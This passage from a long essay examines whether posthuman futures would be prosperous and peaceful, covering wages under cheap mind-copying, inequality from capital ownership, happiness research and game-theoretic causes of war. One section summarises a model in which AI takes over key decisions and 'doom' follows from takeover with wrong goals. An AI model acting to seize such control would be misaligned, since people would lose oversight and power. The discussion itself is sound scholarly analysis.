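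Newer evidence supports part of this. Early farmers in Europe were shorter than the hunter-gatherers before them, but they also had different ancestors, so height alone could not show that their health was worse. In 2022, Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues therefore compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans with the heights their DNA predicted. Relative to the earlier hunter-gatherers, the first farmers were 3.8 centimetres shorter than expected, though the result barely reached statistical significance. The shortfall shrank through the Copper, Bronze and Iron Ages. In 2023, Jay Stock and colleagues studied more regions and found that people in some of them had begun to get shorter before farming arrived. In the Levant and China, where farming developed gradually, body size stayed much the same. Early farming probably harmed health in some places, but these studies do not show a worldwide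 decline that lasted 12,000 years.

Hunter-gatherers were also no healthier than people are now. Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan found in 2007 that life expectancy at birth in modern hunter-gatherer groups ranged from 21 to 37 years. Many children died, although adults often lived into their sixties or seventies. The recovery has spread well beyond the West. Life expectancy in Africa rose from under 40 in 1950 to over 60 today.

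What remains of Verdoux's argument is still a problem for optimists. People kept inventing things for about ten thousand years after farming began, but ordinary living standards barely rose until the last two centuries. Technology can make most people richer, but it doesn't always do so.

Verdoux also complains that transhumanists count the problems technology solves and leave out the ones it creates. Early supporters of the petrol car expected it to reduce pollution because it would rid the streets of horse manure. Leaded petrol and the pesticide DDT also did unintended harm. His future example is Kurzweil's suggestion that police nanobots could protect the world from runaway self-copying ones. If they worked, historians would record a triumph, even though people would only be about as safe as they were before anyone built nanobots.

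This is a fair objection to a list of inventions, but a much weaker one to life expectancy figures, which already include the harm. The Health Effects Institute attributes 8.1 million deaths in 2021 to air pollution, and life expectancy rose to 73 despite them. Mortality figures leave out harm that has not happened yet. A world with thousands of nuclear weapons can have excellent health statistics until someone uses them. Verdoux tries to measure this by counting the kinds of existential risk, finding one or two before 1945 and 23 on a list by Bostrom. But the count depends on how finely one divides the risks, and it is a poor guide to how probable they are.

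### Why growth raised wages

A trend can stop when its cause runs out. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes Amodei's remark that life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75, so a second doubling to 150 would be "on trend". But much of the first doubling came from preventing deaths among infants and children, a gain that a society can make only once. To reach 150, medicine would have to slow ageing.

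Income raises the same problem, so an optimist needs to know why growth made ordinary people richer. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) give the standard explanation that labour and capital have complemented each other. Hammers need workers to use them, so as hammers become plentiful, an extra hammer is worth less and an extra worker is worth more. The rich therefore push wages up when they accumulate capital. In rich countries, capital has usually received between 20% and 40% of income, and wages most of the rest. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States.

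They respond to the economist Thomas Piketty, who argued that wealth concentrates from one generation to the next unless wars, spendthrift heirs or governments interrupt it. They think he was wrong about the past but will be right about a future in which machines can do all the work.

Even now, growth doesn't always reach the typical worker. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019) describe forty years of American growth in which the incomes of the lower half stagnated and labour's share of income fell, and they study automation as a possible cause. *Uneven Growth* (2021), a later version of their paper, argues that new technology increases inequality because it benefits the owners of capital as well as highly skilled workers.

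Whether a posthuman future would bring prosperity depends largely on what kind of posthumans appear. If people merely live longer and think better, their work will still be scarce and wages should keep rising with output, although unenhanced workers may lose out to enhanced ones. If machines or copied minds can do every job, production will no longer need human workers, and growth since 1800 will no longer be a good guide to wages.

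### What copying would do to wages

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson supposes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run it on a computer. The resulting emulation, or "em", thinks and works like the original person, and its owner can copy it as easily as any other software. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred highly productive humans, and the economy to double about every month. In his scenario, wages fall to roughly what it costs to run an em. Humans cannot compete, so those who have investments live on them.

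Wages would fall if workers could be copied cheaply. Suppose a job pays $50,000 a year and a copied worker who does it equally well costs $1,000 a year to run. The first person to run a copy makes a profit of $49,000, so other people run copies too, and the competition for work brings the wage down. Even at a wage of $2,000, a new copy earns its owner $1,000, so copying continues until the wage is close to $1,000. A human in the same job also gets about $1,000, which in most countries is far too little to live on.

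Output can soar at the same time. In one textbook model, output Y depends on capital K and the number of workers L:

Y = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Workers then receive two-thirds of output, so a wage of $50,000 goes with output of $75,000 per worker. If capital stays fixed, the wage is proportional to 1/L^(1/3), where L is the number of workers. For the wage to fall to a fiftieth of its original level, the number of workers has to rise by a factor of 50³, or 125,000. Total output then rises by a factor of 125,000^(2/3), or 2,500, while output per worker falls from $75,000 to $1,500.

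Whether this counts as prosperity depends on who owns the capital and who counts as a person. If the original humans own all the capital in equal shares, each one's income from it rises from $25,000 to $62.5 million a year. But if the copies are people too, nearly everyone earns $1,000 a year, and dividing all output equally would raise that only to $1,500.

Holding capital fixed makes the example too bleak. Investors would put some of the new income into machines, which would raise output per worker. They would still run more copies whenever a copy earned more than a machine, so the wage would end up near the cost of a copy. That cost might be more than $1,000 if machines and copies competed for the same money and materials, and it would be less if computers got cheaper.

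Poverty would also affect an em differently from a human, because an em could live on less money. It needs no food or medicine, and Hanson points out that a pleasant virtual home would cost it very little, although he expects ems to spend most of their time working.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei writes that uploading a mind is almost certainly possible in principle, but probably not within five to ten years of powerful AI. So machines that replace workers may well arrive before copied people do. The order would make little difference to wages, since a machine that did the $50,000 job for $1,000 would lower them just as a copied person would.

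### The race between automation and capital

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models this without copied people. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do whatever human minds can do. Korinek and Suh divide all production into tasks, which machines gradually take over. Machines take over the last task after 20 years in the baseline scenario and after five years in a more aggressive one.

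Wages in the baseline rise slightly at first, then collapse before machines can do everything. Workers who lose their jobs move into the remaining tasks until those tasks can't absorb them all, and some people have to compete with machines directly. From then on workers earn only what a machine doing the same work would earn for its owner. Meanwhile, output growth settles at 18% a year, enough to double output about every four years.

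*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a race between automation, which lowers wages, and the growth of capital that helps people with their remaining tasks, which raises them. If automation gets too far ahead, wages can fall even though some work always needs a human. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but they grow again once automation slows and capital catches up. The fact that earlier machines did not ruin workers is therefore weak evidence about the effects of much faster automation.

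Some jobs might stay human because customers want a person to do them. Coefficient Giving mentions yoga teaching and sport. If enough valuable work were like this, labour would remain scarce and, as Trammell and Patel point out, its share of income could even rise. In a posthuman world, though, the richest customers would be posthumans, and it is hard to know whether they would care about having a human do the work.

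A government could try to protect wages by limiting the number of copies or setting a minimum wage for them. It would need other governments to do the same, because a country that allowed unlimited copying could quickly outgrow its neighbours and put them under pressure to relax their rules.

Under shared ownership, people would lose their wages but gain from the profits, as the original humans do in the example. This would protect them only if they owned a stake before wages collapsed, because afterwards they would have almost nothing to buy one with. Redistribution through taxes could help people who own nothing, if governments were able and willing to collect the taxes.

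None of these measures would guarantee everyone a high income if the population could grow without limit. If each new copy had a right to an equal payment, owners would have another reason to make copies, and the payments would shrink. A society that regards copies as people and wants them all to be rich has to limit copying as well as share its wealth.

### Who would own the machines?

Many people own very little capital. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt overall, and that 42% owned no shares in 2022. For the poorer half of Americans, property makes up about half of what they own, and an ordinary house would contribute nothing to a robot economy.

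Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States, the coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. Because the poor own fewer of the assets that would gain most, Trammell and Patel suggest it would be something like 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national coefficient on record for income is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

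Inequality would keep growing if the rich also saved more and invested better, as they do now. Start-ups often grow fastest while they are still private, when only founders, employees and large investors can own them. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today.

Longer lives could make this worse. Heirs have often broken up large fortunes by spending them. Posthumans who did not die would not need to leave their money to anyone, so those who started rich could stay ahead indefinitely.

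Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that Trammell and Patel conflate several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. He separates their claim that labour's share of income will go to zero from their claim that a global tax on capital is essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. In *Will automation cause runaway inequality?*, an interview for the research group Forethought, Trammell discusses how to measure whether capital is becoming able to reproduce itself. Such a measure would help show whether the first claim is coming true.

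Poverty could end even if inequality became extreme, because a small share of an enormous output can be a lot of money. The world produces about $110 trillion a year, or some $13,400 per person. Twenty years of growth at Korinek and Suh's 18% a year would raise that to about $367,000 if the population stayed the same. Trammell and Patel say that taxes on land and other natural resources could not keep inequality down, since only about 5% of income goes to these resources. But 5% of $367,000 is about $18,000 per person, more than output per person today. Taxing all of that income and sharing it equally could end poverty even if a few people still owned almost everything.

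Trammell and Patel expect the case for redistribution to get stronger, since governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes as a reward for hard work. But the money would be harder to collect, because owners could move their capital abroad more quickly. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and the first raises its tax. If all new investment goes to the second country, the investor would have twice as much there as in the first after about a decade at a return of 5% a year, or in less than a year at a return of 100%.

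Governments already struggle to tax the rich. UTS's *Do tech billionaires dream of shared abundance?* (2026) reports the economist Gabriel Zucman's finding that the very richest people in Europe, Britain and the United States pay almost no income tax. They keep profits inside personal holding companies, and the gains on their assets aren't taxed until they sell. Trammell and Patel also warn that rulers with robot armies could put down a revolt without popular support. If so, people who had lost their wages might have little power to insist on a share.

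### What has to go right

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) sets out the conditions for what it calls cornucopia, a world of vast wealth. First, someone must build AI that does every economically valuable task better than humans. This AI must then take over the main decisions, because slow human managers would otherwise hold growth back. Its goals must match human flourishing, and it must be able to correct those goals as it learns more. If all this happens, and energy and other hardware do not run short, Growiec and Prettner expect growth to approach 20–30% a year, the historical pace of improvement in computing.

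They count human extinction and permanent loss of power together as "doom". It follows if the AI takes over with the wrong goals, or takes over with good goals that it later fails to correct. They supply sets of chances for each step, purely as illustrations, and three of these give the following results:

| Chances of takeover, wrong goals, and failure to correct good ones | No such AI | AI without takeover | Cornucopia | Doom |
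|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| 30%, 30%, 50% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% |

The chance of doom hardly changes, while the chance of cornucopia varies about tenfold, so two people can agree about the danger of AI but disagree widely about the prospect of abundance. The model also treats human consumption as a single total, so it cannot show whether the wealth in a cornucopia would reach everyone.

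### Could poor countries catch up?

Poor countries have been able to grow fast because modern equipment made their many workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect this advantage to disappear when machines can do the work, because a country's income would then depend on how much capital it already had.

Amodei is more hopeful, though not confident. He believes AI is more likely to produce cures and inventions than to fix inequality, because economies depend on people and institutions, some of them corrupt. His "dream scenario" for the developing world is growth of 20% a year, half from better economic decisions made with AI and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current output per person in five to ten years and raise much of the rest of the developing world above the current American level.

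The arithmetic supports only part of this. Amodei puts output per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. At 20% growth, $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. China's figure is around $13,000, so Africa would almost match it in ten years but would have less than half of it in five. Sub-Saharan Africa's population also grows by about 2.5% a year, which would reduce the ten-year figure to about $9,700 and mean that reaching China's level takes about twelve years. Reaching it in five would require output per person to grow by about 45% a year.

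The United States is a more distant target. Ten years of 20% annual growth would multiply output by 6.2, so a country would have to start at about $12,100 per person to reach the US level of $75,000. India, at roughly $2,700, would get to less than $17,000. These figures use market exchange rates. Adjusting for lower prices in poor countries would bring both targets closer.

A growth rate of 20% would be twice the roughly 10% that Amodei gives for the most successful East Asian economies in the late twentieth century. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* notes that global growth of 30% would be unprecedented even for a single country catching up with richer ones. Amodei stresses that his scenario would not happen by default. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he later described the earlier essay as a dream of a civilisation in which "the risks had been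 addressed". Like Kurzweil's forecast, his scenario depends on people having already solved the hardest problems.

Coefficient Giving expects poor countries to fall further behind at first but gain a great deal in the end. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. An employer in Seattle would save $15,000 by replacing a worker who earns $65,000, while an employer in Lilongwe, Malawi, would lose $48,000 by replacing one who earns $2,000. Firms in Seattle would therefore automate first, and Malawi would get the extra output later. If robot costs halved every three years, a robot would take about 14 years to become as cheap as the worker in Lilongwe, who would then face the same pressure on wages.

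In Coefficient Giving's central scenario, automation arrives ten years later in poor countries, and growth under full automation reaches 18% a year. After 25 years, average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. This result depends on very fast growth, which many forecasters do not expect. Coefficient Giving cites a survey in which AI experts, asked to assume rapid progress, forecast growth of about 5% a year in 2050. It also cites an International Monetary Fund scenario in which high adoption of AI adds only about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's output over ten years.

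### Does more income make people happier?

In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer people in a country tend to be happier than poorer ones, but average happiness in the United States had not clearly risen as the country got richer. He suggested that people judge their income by comparing it with other people's, so doubling everyone's income would leave no one better off by comparison.

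Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged this in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, and that satisfaction rises by about the same amount each time income doubles. Easterlin and his co-authors replied that comparisons between countries are irrelevant, and that growth over ten years or more still shows little connection with happiness. The dispute continues, partly because long-running surveys are scarce and sometimes change their questions.

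Researchers have also disagreed about whether money stops helping above a certain income. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day emotional well-being stopped improving at about $75,000 a year, although their overall rating of their lives kept rising. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth analysed 1.7 million smartphone reports from about 33,000 working Americans and found no such limit. Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked together to find out why their results differed, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In 2023 they concluded that well-being levels off at around $100,000 only for roughly the least happy fifth of people and keeps rising with income for everyone else.

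But the effect was small. Between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, typical happiness differed by about five points on a 100-point scale, or a little over one point per doubling. If that rate held at much higher incomes, a thousandfold increase in income would add about 12 points. Nobody knows whether it would, since the data come from present-day Americans. Posthumans might also change their moods directly, as Pearce proposes, and then income would matter even less.

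These surveys cannot show that money causes the happiness, because happier people may also earn more. Studies of windfalls help separate these explanations. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found in 2020 that large lottery prizes made Swedes more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, with smaller effects on happiness and mental health. Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn reported in 2022 on an experiment that gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries. The money made them happier, and recipients in poorer countries gained about three times as much as those in richer ones. However, in a trial that gave low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years, early improvements in stress and mental health had faded by the second year.

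A windfall for a few people cannot show what happens when everyone gets richer, and Easterlin's point about comparison could matter a lot in a posthuman society. An unenhanced person with a comfortable income might feel poor among neighbours who owned planets. Sharing the wealth more widely would reduce that problem and do more good with the same money. If each doubling of income adds about the same satisfaction, then doubling a $2,000 income helps as much as doubling a $75,000 one, but costs $2,000 instead of $75,000.

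## Judging whether posthumans would have reasons to fight

Posthumans might still go to war even if their economy made everyone rich. In 2018 the philosopher Émile Torres argued in the journal *Futures* that posthumans who spread through space would find war extremely hard to avoid. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who also writes about the far future, replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that such posthumans would probably be more peaceful than humans. Most of this disagreement would remain even if posthumans never left Earth.

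### Why Torres expects war

Torres presents endless war in space as a suffering risk, meaning a risk of suffering on a vastly greater scale than any so far. A shorter version of the argument, in Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), has six steps:

1. Colonists would grow apart. Natural selection would differ from world to world, and people would also redesign their own bodies and brains. They would eventually become separate species with different minds, emotions, languages and religions.
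2. Such different species could not trust one another. They would struggle to read each other's motives, and some might doubt that the others were conscious at all.
3. Without trust, preparing to defend yourself looks like preparing to attack. One neighbour starts carrying a knife, so the other buys a gun. This is the "security dilemma", and it can lead to war between sides that both want peace.
4. No government could stop the spiral. The star Gliese 581 is about 20 light-years away, so a call for help from there would take 20 years to reach Earth. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would need another 80 to answer it.
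5. Deterrence would fail too. With billions of species about, the victim of an attack might not know whom to punish. New weapons, such as redirected asteroids, might also outrun defences for long enough to allow a decisive first strike.
6. Even a peaceful species would therefore have a reason to attack first, in case its neighbour did so later.

Torres concludes that people should put off colonising space for as long as possible.

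The legal philosopher John Danaher restates the argument in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018). Hobbes, a seventeenth-century philosopher, held that people without a government to keep order will fight out of competition, fear and the desire for a fearsome reputation. Danaher points out that the argument's premises show only that nobody could rule out a catastrophic war, although Torres sometimes seems to mean that one is likely. No one can rule out war on Earth either, so the weaker conclusion hardly affects the probability of lasting peace.

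Danaher also thinks isolation would make war less likely. Colonies that share no resources and rarely communicate have little to fight about, and he asks why he should care what neighbours 200 light-years away are doing. This argument addresses competition better than fear, because a colony might want nothing its neighbour owns and still worry that the neighbour could send weapons.

### How far police and weapons could reach

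Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate by Kohler, who studied the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires. Kohler suggests that a government can hold territory together if a message takes no more than about three months to arrive and an army no more than about six. Gottlieb infers that a government could control territory up to about six light-months from its capital. Three light-months would fit Kohler's figures better, since no message travels faster than light, but the nearest star is 4.2 light-years away, too far to govern under either limit. Mars is well within Kohler's limits, since radio signals take minutes to get there and the Mariner 7 probe made the trip in 128 days.

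Torres's fourth step is therefore sound for other stars but wrong for Mars. Ćirković objects that Torres treats the two cases as one. He adds that delays of years or decades would resemble those of ancient empires, especially for people with very long lives. Long-lived officials might well tolerate a twenty-year delay in routine administration, but they would still arrive far too late to stop an attack.

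Distance would hamper armies as well as police. An invasion fleet would arrive after decades of travel, cut off from its supplies, to face defenders with a whole planetary system to draw on. If the defenders were losing, they could destroy whatever the invaders had come for. Ćirković also notes that plunder would make no sense when the galaxy contains billions of undefended stars, and that anyone who wanted to spread a religion or ideology could broadcast it with far fewer resources. He calculates that the galaxy-destroying weapons Torres mentions would need the energy released by completely converting the mass of more than 3,000 suns to scatter the stars of the Milky Way, and that the destruction would take tens of millions of years.

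These points make wars of conquest between stars look very unlikely. They apply less to a species that only wants to eliminate a neighbour it fears, because it would need no supplies or occupying army. A 1,000-tonne ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light, as Torres assumes, would carry about as much energy as 700,000 one-megaton bombs. Nobody knows whether the target could detect such a ship and break it up in time.

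Neither argument from distance works inside a single planetary system, because police could reach a conflict and enemies could reach each other. Posthumans would presumably start out in such a system, and Gottlieb observes that they would diverge there anyway, because people would modify their brains and bodies whether or not anyone colonised space. He thinks Torres may have identified a real danger, but that it should be compared with the dangers of staying at home.

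Ćirković goes further, arguing that if diversity leads to war, then it does so on Earth too, and Torres ought to favour suppressing it everywhere. He calls that conclusion repugnant and blames the worst atrocities in history on attempts to impose uniformity. His argument gives a good reason not to suppress diversity, but it does not show that diversity is safe. A free and varied society could be worth having even if it carried a greater risk of war.

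### Would posthumans leave aggression behind?

Ćirković's main reply is that aggression, defence of territory and favouritism towards relatives are products of natural selection. He argues that "postbiological" beings, such as minds running on computers, would have no genes to pass on and could copy themselves easily, so they would shed the drives that helped their ancestors reproduce. He accepts that clashing goals and ideologies could cause conflict, but he distinguishes conflict from aggression and puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects such clashes to end in war.

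Ćirković had already made much of this case in *Against the Empire* (2008), where he accused transhumanists of inconsistency for explaining human conquest and expansion by evolution, yet expecting beings who have escaped evolution to go on conquering and expanding. He compared an advanced civilisation that keeps spreading to gain resources (an "empire-state") with one that stays compact and tries to use what it has more efficiently (a "city-state"). He thought the city-state more likely, partly because astronomers have seen no sign of a galactic empire.

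Ćirković is right that nobody should assume posthumans would inherit the human taste for revenge or glory. But he treats the suppression of biological drives as the essential feature of being postbiological, which makes his conclusion true by definition. That leaves open whether real posthumans would be postbiological in his sense. Under Bostrom's definition, a very long healthy life is enough to make someone posthuman, regardless of temperament. An uploaded human would begin as a copy of a human brain, including its capacity for anger. A drive can also outlast the conditions that produced it. People in rich countries still crave sugar and fat, although few risk starvation.

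Natural selection might not end either. It needs only variation, inheritance and differences in number of descendants, and minds that copy themselves could have all three. If some wanted many copies and others wanted none, the first kind would soon outnumber the second. Ćirković uses much the same reasoning elsewhere in his reply. To show that some goals would be rarer than others, he imagines one machine devoted to making spaceships and another to making paperclips. He says the spaceship-maker would win any realistic conflict and fill the universe with its values. If so, competition among posthumans would still reward expansion and success in war.

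Nor would avoiding empire be enough for peace. Among his historical precedents for the city-state, Ćirković lists the cities of ancient Greece, which were small and independent and fought one another constantly. (He does call history the weakest of his arguments.)

### War without aggression

The political scientist James Fearon supplies much of what Ćirković asks for, because he explains war without assuming an aggressive drive. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that war is wasteful. If both sides can foresee roughly how a war would end, they could agree to that result beforehand and avoid the losses of fighting.

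Suppose two countries dispute $100. Either can go to war at a cost of $20 to each side, with an even chance of winning everything. War is then worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, let the whole prize be worth 1, let p be the chance that country A wins, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs. A peaceful division in which A gets x is better for both than war if

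p − c_A < x < p + c_B

As long as war is costly, some value of x satisfies this. Fearon does assume that the prize can be divided and that neither side enjoys gambling.

This is a problem for Torres too. Fearon argues that neither the absence of a world government nor the security dilemma can explain war by itself, because frightened rivals would still gain from a settlement. Torres explains why neighbouring species would fear one another and arm themselves, but not why they would fail to make a deal.

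One obstacle to a deal is private information. Each side knows more about its own strength and resolve than its rival does, and each has a reason to bluff. If both countries in the example feel sure of winning, each expects $80 from war, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. Fearon illustrates this with the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders expected to win easily and made few concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japanese leaders could not correct the Russians' mistake, because nobody would have believed them if they had simply claimed to be strong, and explaining their plan would have spoiled it. Torres's species would be especially prone to such mistakes because their minds and languages would be alien to one another.

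War can also happen when both sides know everything but cannot trust each other to keep a deal later, which is called a commitment problem. Suppose two sides want a prize worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. One side has a 60% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance later, because its rival is growing stronger.

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Declining side's chance of winning | 60% | 20% |
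| What it expects from war | 50 | 10 |
| What its rival expects from war | 30 | 70 |
| What it could get in a deal both prefer to war | 50 to 70 | 10 to 30 |

A permanent split that gives the declining side 60 and its rival 40 would suit both better than fighting now. But once the rival is strong enough to expect 70 from a war, it will demand at least 70. That leaves the declining side with at most 30, less than the 50 it can get by attacking today.

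The rival could try to keep the peace by giving up more at the start. Let w be the share of the prize's total value that comes before the balance of power shifts, and suppose that each side would lose a tenth of what is then left by fighting later. Even if the rival hands over everything until the shift, the declining side gets at most 100w + 30(1 − w). This is less than 50 whenever w is below about 29%, so attacking is the better choice if little of the prize's value comes before the shift.

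Neither side in this example is greedy by nature or mistaken about the other. According to Fearon, the declining side fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger, rather than an attack. He sees this motive in Germany's willingness to risk war in 1914, when its leaders worried about growing Russian power, though he doesn't think it caused the First World War on its own.

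Long lives could make the problem worse. People who expected to live for thousands of years might care a great deal about later divisions of the prize, which would lower w. In Fearon's own version, the declining side attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning now and later, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the sides value the next period compared with this one. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so almost any expected decline becomes a reason to attack. Fearon assumes that the rival will later take as much as it can get. If it would instead leave the declining side as much as possible, as in the table, even a very patient side will attack only when the shift in power is worth more than the two sides' combined costs. Here the shift is worth 40 and the costs come to 20. If war cost each side 20 instead of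 10, attacking would bring 40 and waiting could bring as much, so the reason to attack would disappear. Peace among posthumans would thus depend heavily on how costly war was and how suddenly one group could overtake another.

A large advantage to striking first creates another commitment problem. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time and each side still loses 10 by fighting. An attack is then worth 60 to either side, and 100 can't be divided so that both get 60. If the first attacker won only 55% of the time, an attack would be worth 45, and any split that gave each side at least 45 would hold. Ćirković's military argument is relevant because if defenders nearly always won, an attack would be worth very little and almost any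 settlement would be stable. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have ever been large enough to cause war on their own, but posthuman weapons might make them large enough.

Some prizes seem impossible to divide, such as a throne that two princes claim. Fearon thinks rivals can usually get round this by taking turns or paying compensation. Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are really commitment problems. The princes could toss a coin, for instance, but the loser might fight anyway. Slantchev (2005), in *The Causes of War*, lists another cause, the cost of peace. If two rivals each had to spend 45 on weapons to deter the other, only 10 of the original 100 would be left to share. A war would cost them 20 in total and might let the winner disarm. If the alternative were a thousand years of armed peace, war could become seriously tempting.

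Fearon's model shows that beings that don't like fighting can still have reasons to fight, but it cannot show how often they would. With Ćirković's undefended stars available, most of what posthumans could gain by fighting would be small compared with what they would lose in a war. They might still fight over things those stars cannot replace, such as nearby resources, control of shared rules or safety from a growing rival.

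### Could posthumans open their minds to one another?

If minds ran as software, rivals could inspect each other's code, which people cannot do with brains. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out what such inspection could achieve in *Program Equilibrium* (2004). He used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or attack. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the victim 0. Each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1.

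Tennenholtz let each player submit a computer program that reads the other player's program before it acts. Suppose both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and attacks otherwise. Both then cooperate and get 3. A player who submits anything else will face an attack and get 1 at most, so neither has a reason to switch. This works even if they play only once, which Fearon's gunslingers need because a dead player can't retaliate in the next round.

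The program is fragile, because one extra space in the other player's code would trigger an attack. Later researchers found more robust versions. Mihaly Barasz and colleagues (2014) studied programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them. Caspar Oesterheld (2019) proposed one that usually simulates its opponent's response to it and copies the result, but occasionally cooperates without simulating, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever.

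Even then, peace is only one possible outcome. Two programs that always attack are also in equilibrium, and Tennenholtz showed that many unequal outcomes can be equilibria too. Players would also have to know that the code they had read was the code that would run. A posthuman could show its rival a friendly program and hide a hostile copy, or rewrite itself after the inspection. Across interstellar distances, the code would be years out of date when it arrived. Inspection might also reveal a posthuman's war plans, the same risk that worried Japan's leaders. An inspector that read both minds and reported only whether they were sincere could help, if both sides trusted it.

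Inspection alone would not prevent the war in the worked example, because both sides already know everything. The declining side needs to be sure its rival will still honour a split of 60 to 40 after growing stronger. A posthuman able to edit its own goals might make itself permanently content with 40, which no human government can do. But a rival civilisation would contain many minds, and new ones would keep appearing. All of them would have to accept the change, and the declining side would have to be able to check that they had.

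Fearon describes a less exotic remedy, in which European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains to remove the motive for a preventive war. Suppose the rising side in the example limited its growth so that the declining side would still have a 40% chance of winning a later war. The rising side would then expect 50 from a war, which leaves up to 50 for the declining side, as much as it could get by attacking now. A world authority that enforced agreements would also solve the problem, provided it did not become a danger itself.

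### Making posthumans more moral

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu want research into drugs or genetic changes that would directly strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Their argument in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) is that human morality evolved in small groups, so most people care far more about family and friends than about strangers or future generations, while technology allows ever smaller groups to kill more people. They had warned in 2008 that making people cleverer would increase this danger unless people also became morally better.

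The philosopher John Harris objected in 2011 that treatments that made wrongdoing impossible would take away the freedom that gives good conduct its value. He preferred to improve people's reasoning. Persson and Savulescu replied that a kind person is no less free than a cruel one. For predicting peace, a more pressing worry is that stronger moral feelings may not make people more peaceful, since people often fight out of loyalty or a sense of injustice. Carsten De Dreu and colleagues reported in 2010 that men who inhaled the hormone oxytocin cooperated more with their own group and became readier to act against a threatening rival group. But even the hormone's basic effects are in doubt, because a large 2020 replication of the best-known experiment on oxytocin and trust found no overall effect.

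A treatment that made people hate killing would in effect raise the cost of war, which makes peace easier to reach in Fearon's model. But the first side to take it would get worse terms. Suppose two sides have an even chance of winning 100 and fighting costs each of them 10. Neither will accept less than 40. If one side's horror of killing adds 30 to its costs, it will accept anything above 10, so its rival can demand almost 90. Governments would therefore want proof that their rivals were taking the treatment too. Persson and Savulescu face a similar difficulty with individuals, since the people most likely to use a terrible weapon are among the least likely to volunteer for treatment.

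### Humans against posthumans

A war between posthumans and ordinary humans might be far more one-sided than a war between posthumans who could do each other serious harm. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, who write on law and bioethics, warned in 2002 that posthumans would probably regard unenhanced people as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary humans might foresee this and try to kill the posthumans first. The three called for an international treaty to ban cloning and inheritable genetic changes in humans.

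Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* that any society runs some risk of one group enslaving or killing another, and that modern societies control this risk with laws and institutions that already protect people of very different abilities. He also doubted that enhancement would produce two separate species, and expected a continuum in which enhanced and unenhanced people overlapped. He pointed out that the tallest 90% of the population don't band together to kill or enslave the shortest 10% today, although they could.

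The comparison with height is reassuring about small enhancements that spread gradually. Tall people have no common cause, they have short relatives, and a short person with a gun is as dangerous as a tall one. The state can also overpower any group of them. These things might not be true if a small group became vastly more capable within a few years. The record of societies that gained a great military advantage over their neighbours is much less comforting. European settlers and their diseases killed most of the Aboriginal people of Tasmania within a few decades of the first British settlement in 1803.

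The pre-emptive attack that Annas and colleagues fear is the preventive war of the worked example, with humans as the declining side. Humans might have a good chance of stopping the first posthumans and almost none later. They could have this motive to attack even if neither side despised the other, so laws against discrimination would not remove it. A slow transition would help, as would a reliable guarantee of human safety that posthumans could not later withdraw.

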